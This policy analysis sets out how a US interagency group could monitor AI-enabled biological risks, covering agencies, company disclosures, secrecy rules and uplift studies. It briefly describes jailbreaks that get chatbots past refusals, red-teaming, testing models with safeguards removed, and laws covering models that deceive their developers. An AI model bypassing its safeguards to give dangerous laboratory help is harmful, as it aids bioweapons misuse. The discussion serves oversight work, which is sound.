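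People increasingly use biological design tools and general-purpose AI models together, which makes the group's scope harder to set. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, expects agents to coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. Pannu also cites ABC-Bench, a test in which AI models wrote code that could run in a real laboratory. A group that watched only design tools could miss a sharp change in who is able to use them. But if it followed every new chatbot, it would spend most of its time on products that have little to do with biology. It could include general-purpose models that can operate biological tools or give useful help in a laboratory.

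A threshold for the computing power used in training would shorten the list further. *AI and biosecurity* holds that only a narrow set of biological models currently warrants oversight, and suggests starting with those trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations. A high threshold makes sense for regulation because it spares small developers, but for monitoring it would leave out many of the tools that *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* describes that need less computing power.

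Training data may be a better guide to scope than model size. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a proposal to protect a narrow band of biological data and leave the rest open. The protected data would link the genetics of viruses to traits such as transmissibility or immune evasion. A small model trained on such data deserves more attention than a huge one trained on plant enzymes. But developers do not always disclose their training data, so the group could not rely on this test alone.

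The monitoring group should track risks, and it should record a benefit when that benefit changes how serious a risk is or when a proposed safeguard would sacrifice it. It doesn't need to follow every medical advance. Benefits already have promoters inside the government. Nextgov notes that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI to speed up research. With a small staff, the group could easily become another source of good news about AI. But the AI tools that create risks can also help researchers design vaccines and antibodies, and faster defences reduce the harm a new pathogen could do. If the group ignored these benefits, it would misjudge the danger and might recommend restrictions without knowing which benefits they would prevent.

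**The group must decide whether to cover other countries as well as the United States.** Agencies have more authority at home, and they can call American developers with questions. Monitoring foreign work requires translation, intelligence and help from allies. However, a model's origin matters little once anyone can download it. Feilim Mac Gabhann, of Johns Hopkins and the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, told the National Academies workshop that 98 percent of published studies in computational science share their code. Gronvall pointed out that stopping research in the United States does not prevent it elsewhere. Because a domestic scope would miss a foreign model that Americans use every day, and a worldwide scope has no natural limit, the group could start with openly released models from any country and leave closed foreign programs to the intelligence agencies.

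### Turning the choices into a working scope

The evidence favours a broad scope with a short list of priorities. The scope would cover any AI system that could change what people can do with pathogens or toxins, regardless of who paid for it or where it came from. The group would closely examine only the few systems on the priority list, chosen for their training data, the laboratory tasks they help with and how easily people can get them.

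That list should describe capabilities, not just name organisms. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that static lists will fail if new organisms become relatively easy to design. The paper considered this well beyond the AI systems of its day but warned that the ability might be closer than it seemed.

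The group should also write down what it has decided not to monitor, and who is monitoring it instead. If it leaves outbreak simulations to the CDC, for example, it needs to tell the CDC, or each may assume the other is monitoring them.

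## Choosing the participants and securing their information

The monitoring covers private models, foreign models and automated laboratories, which is too much for any one agency to follow. The July 2026 policy does not say which agencies will join the monitoring group, so the list below is an inference from their existing duties. Agencies learn different things depending on whether they award grants, inspect laboratories, test AI models or investigate crimes.

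### The candidate agencies

| Candidate | What it can see that others cannot | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP and the National Security Council (NSC) | Every agency's plans for carrying out the policy and, through the NSC, intelligence and military reporting | Laboratories, test results of its own and a large staff |
| CAISI and the rest of NIST | Unreleased AI models, sometimes with their safeguards removed | Power to demand a model, and settled leadership |
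| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Biomedical proposals before the work starts, and the running of GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences | Knowledge of privately funded models |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Laboratories that hold listed human pathogens, and unusual outbreaks | A view of work done only on computers |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's preparedness office | Which drugs and vaccines the country could field against a new threat | A view of research before publication |
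| Department of Agriculture | Diseases of crops and livestock, and the laboratories that hold those microbes | Any duty that brings it into contact with AI developers |
| Department of Energy and its national laboratories | How biological models perform on the largest government computers, including classified ones | Distance from the technology, which it also builds |
| Department of Homeland Security | Weak points in infrastructure, and forensic study of biological attacks | Stable biological offices |
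| Department of Defense | Military research on biological defence | Freedom to share much of it with civilian agencies |
| Intelligence agencies | The intentions and closed programs of foreign governments and groups | Freedom to share sources, and broad powers to collect inside the country |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Suspicious people and purchases inside the United States | Freedom to discuss open cases |
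| Department of State | Other governments' rules, worries and positions in weapons talks | Technical testing |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office | License applications for sensitive microbes, equipment and software | A view of openly published models, which export rules mostly leave alone |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Early proposals in computing and basic biology, and requests for research computing time | A security mission |

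A joint group helps most when two agencies each hold half of the evidence for a finding. For example, the NSF might pay for the mathematics behind a genome model while NIH pays for the experiments that supply its training data. Each grant would look ordinary to the agency that funded it, and only someone with both files would notice that the project could predict how a virus evades immunity.

Fourteen offices are too many for regular working meetings. A core group of seven could handle most meetings: OSTP, CAISI, NIH, the CDC, Energy, the FBI and one representative of the intelligence agencies. Between them they can follow new models, new research and people who may want to misuse either. The other seven would join when a subject falls within their field. If a new tool could predict how a wheat disease overcomes resistant crops, for example, Agriculture should lead the discussion. An agency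 that attends only by invitation may never hear of a finding that concerns it, so OSTP should send the agenda and the results to all fourteen.

Some candidate agencies have a stake in the technology. The Department of Energy's laboratories build biological models, and NIH pays others to build them, so officials at both have reasons to judge the models favorably. Without these agencies, the group would lose much of its expertise. OSTP could instead include them and ask an agency without a stake, such as the FBI or the CDC, to question each assessment that a sponsoring agency writes.

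Homeland Security is the hardest candidate to place, because officials have reorganized the parts that dealt with biological threats. Its role may grow again. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in September, that would make the department's cybersecurity agency coordinate the protection of genetic data systems. Stolen genetic data could let an outsider train a dangerous model, and the department would be well placed to learn of the theft.

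### White House biosecurity staff

OSTP can call these agencies together, but it needs people to prepare meetings, chase late answers and judge technical claims. A Washington Post article of August 2026, available in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, gives the most detailed public account of White House staffing. According to former officials, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity by the end of Biden's term, coordinating the agencies that deal with biological hazards and giving scientific advice to senior officials.

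The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Since then, the work has been done by a small, changing group that has included an Air Force doctor, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, someone from RAND who worked part-time, and a junior fellow who had no security clearance. The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. Two of the former officials said the NSC's health security unit had closed too.

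The staffing figures come from anonymous sources. Three former officials supplied the figure of 30, and two of them had worked for both presidents, which makes party loyalty a less likely explanation for their account. But former staff may judge their successors harshly, and the newspaper published no staff list to check the count against. Paul Friedrichs, a retired general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said on the record that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

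A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official called the Biden-era policy on DNA orders inadequate and technically limited, despite the staff devoted to it. The official did not address the questions about staffing, so the White House has neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers. The figure of 30 covers biosecurity in general, so it is a poor staffing target for a group that only follows AI.

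Matters may have improved since August. The same article cites a Politico report that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. In October Trump named four people to lead his AI task force, none of whom holds a health or biology post. It is unclear whether the White House has hired any biosecurity specialists.

OSTP could begin with two or three officials on loan from the core agencies. They would need security clearances, and they would need to stay for at least a year because the changing group of participants that the former officials described cannot build knowledge of a fast-moving field. The home agencies could recall their officials early, but a written agreement with each agency on the length of the loan would reduce that risk.

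### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI is the obvious source of technical evidence, because companies already let it test models before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which is important in biology because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it if someone bypasses the refusal.

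The centre is small for this job. It receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. CSIS had already urged Congress to fund NIST and CAISI in proportion to their responsibilities, while the administration was proposing cuts to both.

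CAISI also leads an existing interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI was then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The founding members came from NIH, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

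Members develop tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Their work covers chemical and biological security as well as nuclear security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. The national laboratories provide specialists and secure facilities. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced in December 2024 that it was one of the ten participating laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

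NIST updated its announcement on May 4, 2026, to say that the TRAINS taskforce had continued to expand and included participants from more than ten agencies, though it did not name the newcomers. The testing agreements that CAISI signed that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow evaluators from across government to take part through TRAINS.

The taskforce's status since then is uncertain. NIST had presented TRAINS as a way to carry out Biden's national security memorandum on AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a replacement that rescinded Biden's framework for AI in national security, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. This did not necessarily end the taskforce, because agencies can cooperate on testing without a presidential order. But NIST's update came a month before the change, so it doesn't show whether the taskforce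 continued afterward. OSTP could find out by asking CAISI when TRAINS last met and which agencies attended.

Even if TRAINS is still working, OSTP needs another group because TRAINS tests models, which is only part of the monitoring mandate. TRAINS has no evident role in following research papers, automated laboratories or attempts to buy dangerous DNA, and its founding members did not include the CDC, Agriculture, the FBI or the State Department. But its members have tested models together, and companies have already agreed to give them access, so the monitoring group would waste time negotiating the same access again. The group could decide which biological questions matter and ask TRAINS to run the tests. CSIS proposes something similar for biological design tools, with CAISI in the lead and TRAINS in support.

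However, the group would have to secure the results. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) attributes this to an instruction from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who cited national security. The Associated Press confirms that publication stopped but does not give that explanation. Officials at the CDC or the NSF could once have read the findings in a public report but may now need permission to see them.

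The Associated Press reports that opinion is divided over the White House's request that CAISI report to it informally. Some critics fear officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the link to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a simple protection against softened findings would be to send TRAINS members each technical report when the testers finish it, before any White House office edits it.

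### The Super Intelligence Force

The remit of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, includes biology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas for the report that the force commissioned from the president's science advisers: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, "biosecurity and dual-use applications", and the control of models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter also covers biological threats and risks to agriculture.

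Biology is a small part of the task force's work, though. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up three committees to deal with reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. Its leaders other than Clayton come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the government's personnel office. None of the leaders is assigned to follow biological design tools.

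The force is also temporary, at least on paper. Its charter, adopted on October 15, runs for 120 days, until February 12, 2027. The science advisers' study is a single report, while monitoring has to continue as models change. The force covers some of the same subjects as the monitoring group but has not taken over its job.

The monitoring group and the science council's risk study could help each other. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, will lead the study. According to a Particle News summary, he co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. Kratsios could therefore give the council the monitoring group's evidence before it writes the study. The summary also mentions worries about industry influence, since the council's members include several technology executives. Evidence from CDC and NIH scientists would give the council another source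 on biology.

The force's planned warning system for AI laboratories may be the part of its work that matters most for monitoring. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who leads the reporting committee, is to develop it. The system should cover jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot give dangerous laboratory advice would be a biological warning as well as a security one. OSTP should ask Michael now to add a line to the reporting form for noting whether biology was involved, and to forward the reports where it was.

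So far, companies have no new legal duty to report. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Under its charter, the force is reportedly asked to consider whether notification should become compulsory.

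### What AI companies know and how the group could learn it

The companies that build the leading models know more about them than anyone in government. They can run thousands of tests before release and see how customers use a model afterwards. Federal officials could get some of this knowledge through five routes.

| Route | What companies disclose | Who receives it | Can anyone compel it? | Can officials pass it on? |
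|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Access to models, including unreleased ones | CAISI, and other agencies' testers through TRAINS | No | It depends on each agreement |
| Company briefings | Whatever the company chooses | The officials it meets | No | Yes, within the limits on trade secrets and classified material |
| System cards | A summary of safety tests and safeguards | Everyone | Partly, under California law | Yes |
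| State reports | Serious incidents and some risk assessments | State officials | Yes, by the state | California may share incident reports with the federal government |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits inside the company | Mainly the company's board and auditors | No | Only what companies choose to supply |

#### Testing agreements

Testing agreements give the deepest access, since government scientists can ask a model their own questions. But the agreements depend on companies' goodwill. A company that dislikes the results can withhold its next model, so CAISI has a reason to avoid confrontation. The president's June 2026 order on AI set up a voluntary system for examining leading models before release, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasizes cyber defence. Testers who have only a few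 days with a model could easily treat biology as secondary.

The agreements cover a handful of large developers, and the administration did not publish their terms when it announced the latest ones in May. The monitoring group should first ask CAISI for a list of what each agreement allows. The group needs to know which agencies may see raw results, which may see only conclusions, and whether an agency may act on what it learns.

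#### Company briefings

A briefing can reach officials sooner than a written report. OpenAI briefed the White House and other agencies in 2026. A year earlier, it hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters to discuss biological defence. The company told The Washington Post that it also wanted to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of its GPT model for biological defence.

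The company decides what to present at such meetings, and it has products to sell to the same audience. Separate briefings may also leave agencies with different impressions. The monitoring group could ask for one joint session after each major release, send its questions in advance and keep a shared record. It should ask every developer the same questions, so that a gap in one company's answers is easy to notice.

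#### System cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests, known risks and safeguards. Anyone can read the card, so officials at different agencies can discuss it without lawyers or clearances. CSIS used system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic to show that both companies saw their models' biological abilities grow during 2025. Officials who read a company's cards in order can also see when it changes a test or raises a threshold.

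A company's own employees write its system cards and choose the tests, and they may have good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker. An average score can also hide an important result. CSIS describes an Anthropic trial in which the participants' average score stayed below the company's danger threshold while one employee working with the model scored well above it. An official who saw only the average would not know to ask about that person. System cards also usually appear on the day of release, too late for the group to influence the release.

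#### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives the state the power that federal officials lack. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties and must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and issue a report with each new model. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

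Companies must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state may forward incident reports to the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use a model for months before selling it. The law restricts these summaries more than incident reports, allowing only state staff who need them to read them.

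The law's definition of an incident is its weak point for biology. It mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer, so a sudden improvement in a model's ability to plan virus experiments would not count. The law also leaves out small biological design tools and models built for a narrow purpose. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours.

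OSTP could ask California for a standing arrangement to forward reports of any incident that involves biology. Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so it would be politically awkward for the administration to rely on one. But the request would need no funding, and the state has the authority to agree to it.

#### The White House Accord

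On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the first as monitoring of models during training and use, covering subjects that include biosecurity and chemical threats. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* explains that an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and that an outside auditor and the company's board provide further review.

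The companies have since promised to create the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of December 4. An independent committee to oversee those teams should meet by January 31, 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but they have nothing similar to check for the monitoring group.

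The accord could produce the most useful biological evidence, because auditors may see both test results and records of misuse. But it is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding" and self-policing. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check that companies comply. OSTP could ask Clayton and Cairncross, who lead the working group on carrying out the accord, to request a short biological annex to each audit, covering what the auditor tested and what the company fixed. The best time to ask is before the auditors' contracts are final.

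#### Compulsion

None of the federal routes gives the monitoring group a right to information. Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large models relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A new executive order could use the Act again if Congress keeps it in force. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, covers the Act in one appendix and proposed legislation in another.

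Andrew Ferguson, a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, chairs the FTC, which can also order companies to answer written questions about their business practices, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. Such an order could cover how companies test and monitor their models, but it suits an occasional study better than monthly reporting of results. Confidentiality rules would limit what the FTC could share.

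Voluntary access is the better starting point, because companies tend to answer legal demands narrowly and government testers need help from the companies' engineers. Voluntary access works less well once a finding threatens a product launch, so the group should keep a record of every request that a company refuses or leaves unanswered. If refusals become common, that record would be the best evidence to support asking Congress for a reporting law.

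### Classified information

Some of the most important evidence will be secret, such as intelligence about a foreign weapons program. A test showing exactly where a chatbot gives dangerous help may also need protection. Officials at NIH, Agriculture and the NSF often do unclassified work, and an expert without a clearance cannot attend a classified discussion. The former officials describe even a White House biosecurity fellow who lacked a clearance.

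The government's main channels for AI go to security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum in June, went to the heads of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, State, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, among others. It did not go to the secretaries of Commerce, Health and Human Services, or Agriculture, whose departments include CAISI, NIH and the CDC and hold most of the government's knowledge of plant and animal disease. The president's science adviser did receive it, so OSTP can connect these departments with the security agencies.

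The first remedy is to sponsor a clearance for at least one scientist and one deputy from every core agency. Clearances can take months, so OSTP should start the process before it needs them. The group could then hold most meetings at an unclassified level and move to a secure room only for items that require one. Intelligence analysts already write reports with a separate, less sensitive summary that others can share. From such a summary, NIH might learn that a certain type of training data deserves protection without learning which country had tried to obtain it.

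Classifying everything would be simpler but would defeat part of the group's purpose, because university biosafety committees and DNA suppliers cannot respond to warnings they never receive. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety are "of immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them publicly. The group could partly address that concern by publishing a yearly list of the subjects it examined, even if it kept the findings secret.

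### Trade secrets

Companies worry that a competitor could learn how they build or test a model. Under federal law, an official who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold confidential business information from people who request it. These protections make companies more willing to talk, but they also make cautious officials reluctant to send documents to other agencies.

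The solution is to agree on rules for sharing a company's documents with other agencies before any documents arrive. Each new CAISI agreement could name the agencies in the monitoring group and state what they may receive. Companies could mark only the secret passages of a report as confidential, rather than the whole report. For many purposes, the group needs only a conclusion. For example, the CDC can prepare for a model that gives better laboratory advice without knowing how the company trained it.

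Homeland Security's program for protected critical infrastructure information is a possible precedent. When a company volunteers details of a weakness in a power system, for example, the government promises not to release them to the public, and private parties cannot use them directly in a civil lawsuit. A biological test of an AI model may or may not qualify, so OSTP would need legal advice or a new law. A promise that also barred agencies from acting on what they learned would be too strong, because a company could then prevent government action by disclosing a problem early.

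Grant proposals need similar care because scientists submit unpublished ideas to NIH and the NSF in confidence, and they might write less candidly if other agencies could read everything. Program officers at the two agencies could look for relevant projects themselves and give the group descriptions without names, then seek fuller access only for the few that cause concern.

### Outside advisers

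Much of the best expertise is outside government, but the monitoring group is exempt from the publicity rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act only if every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. Giving one professor a regular seat could therefore bring the group under the Act. A scientist from Los Alamos or most other national laboratories could do the same, because contractors run those laboratories and employ their staff. A temporary appointment of a few weeks would not solve the problem.

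OSTP can still hear from these people, because the Act's regulations let officials consult outsiders who give their own views rather than a joint recommendation. A virologist and an AI engineer could brief the group separately, with the federal members drawing the conclusions. For a question that needs a collective answer, OSTP could commission a study from the National Academies, which work under separate rules, or use the president's science council. An Academies study usually takes a year or more, so it suits lasting questions, such as which kinds of data need protection, better than questions about a model due for release next week.

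Advisers may also have money at stake. Someone who understands a company's biological tests well may have helped write them or may hope to work for the company. But excluding everyone with industry ties would remove many of the people who know most. The group should ask each adviser to declare employers, grants and shareholdings in writing, and should not let anyone assess a model from a company that pays them. For important judgments, it could consult two experts independently. If they disagree, the group should record both views, because disagreement between specialists is often the first sign that nobody has run the right test.

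## Measuring what AI systems can do in biology

The monitoring group will receive many kinds of test results, and some are much better evidence of uplift than others. Exam-style scores are the weakest evidence. Probing by experts is somewhat better, and computer exercises in which novices work with and without AI are better still. Controlled trials in a real laboratory are the strongest, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence officials receive will be weaker.

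### Knowledge tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are popular because anyone can run the same questions on two companies' models, or on this year's model and last year's, and compare the scores.

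The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used benchmark, contains difficult questions about solving practical problems in virus research. A leading model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. This shows that the model can answer an expert's questions, but a novice may not know which questions to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

Benchmarks also stop showing whether models are improving once every new model passes them. LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, covers practical research tasks such as reading figures and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that by April 2026 models had come close to the maximum score on parts of it, and introduces a harder replacement with more than 1,900 tasks. Questions can also leak into training data. According to the biodefense newsletter *Five Things* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models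 for biological risk, keeps some questions unpublished to prevent this and puts unique strings of text in its tests to detect leaks.

Some newer benchmarks come closer to real research. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro has 129 problems in computational biology, each requiring a chain of decisions in which one plausible mistake spoils the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7 percent of them. OpenAI wrote the test and reported that its own model did best, but it gave 50 of the problems to an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, for independent scoring. *TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026) describes a test in which models design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model, was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

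Low scores like these are evidence that models cannot yet replace a scientist. They are weaker evidence about how much a model can help one, because the scientist can supply the judgment the model lacks.

### Expert red-teaming

Specialists can learn more by questioning a model for hours and judging whether its answers would help an attacker. They can ask follow-up questions when a reply is vague and recognize mistakes that are stated confidently. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples of models' guidance to argue that motivated users could already get help with biological weapons.

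If an expert draws out one dangerous answer, that shows the model can give it. It doesn't show how often other people would get that answer or whether they could use it, because the expert knows what to ask and which replies to discard. The results also depend heavily on which experts take part, and there are often only a few.

A failure to find anything is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Automated tests have the same problem. In one of Anthropic's exercises, human participants had two to three hours to model and design RNA sequences, while the AI model had a limited budget of computing time and text. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the people received two to ten times more resources than the model. The estimate roughly compares wages with computing prices, but the critics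 sensibly propose that Anthropic publish how the score changes as the model's budget grows.

### Computer-based tasks with novices

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and, for the second half of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

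Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer computing tasks, each under one condition only.

The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a little more than a threefold increase. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without AI.

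Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, which may have given the novices an advantage. AI models alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices using models scored 25.3 percent, which suggests that many participants did not know how to use the tools well or when to trust them.

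The exception was a long virology task on which the two groups scored about the same. The researchers had given every participant the most important scientific paper, and they think this removed much of the advantage of having AI. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the right source quickly. The researchers had also accidentally omitted some of the virology task's instructions, so its result deserves less weight.

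The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could affect their effort, and a few found the questions from two public tests online. The finding that 89.6 percent of AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards comes from an analysis of what they wrote, so that figure would include anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it.

Developers run smaller studies of this kind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Each used one AI model, either the company's new Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Assessors scored the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, yet concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.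 The trial can't support this conclusion because it compared the models only with each other, and not with a baseline such as a search engine.

### Controlled trials in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on hands-on work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

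Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The organizers gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

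| Result | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2 percent (4 people) | 6.6 percent (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| What the researchers had expected for the central tasks | 40.4 percent | 18.8 percent |

The difference of one person on the main measure is not statistically significant. The bigger problem is the small number of successes, which gave the trial only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. It could easily have missed an effect that would matter for security.

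Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). They estimated a probability of about 85 percent that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

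Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, though it rarely helped them finish.

The trial left out several steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Funders commented on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main measure before the trial began, which made it hard to change later to suit a funder.

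### Why the two studies point in different directions

One study found a large effect and the other found none on its main measure, but they measured different things. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares them and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is a reasonable reading because a chatbot can do much of a digital task itself, but in the laboratory someone still has to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show manual techniques.

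The scoring also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, so help with any of them raised the average. Completing the central tasks in the laboratory required success at all three, and most people failed at assembling DNA or producing the virus. Help with growing cells could not change the main result for someone who then failed at either of those steps. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a novice was unlikely to notice.

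The 4.16 is a ratio of odds and the 1.4 is a ratio of probabilities, and the studies also had different participants and tasks. Dividing one number by the other therefore doesn't show how much harder laboratory work is.

The studies' one shared finding is that novices used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Uplift could therefore rise without any new scientific ability in the models, for example if a product monitored the work through a phone camera and alerted the user when something looked wrong.

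### Why mid-2025 results do not settle what current models do

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later. By late 2026, developers had replaced the models in both studies several times. Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4, which participants in both studies could use, were not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that newer models are. It made this statement, reported in the Indian Express article *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, to explain why it had tightened its rules. It did not publish a trial to support the comparison, but it has little commercial reason to tell customers and regulators that its products are more dangerous than they are.

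People also use models differently now. In 2025, participants in the laboratory trial mostly typed questions and read the answers. Agents that run specialist software might now avoid some of the sequence mistakes that held those participants back. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to what happens when models have better tools.

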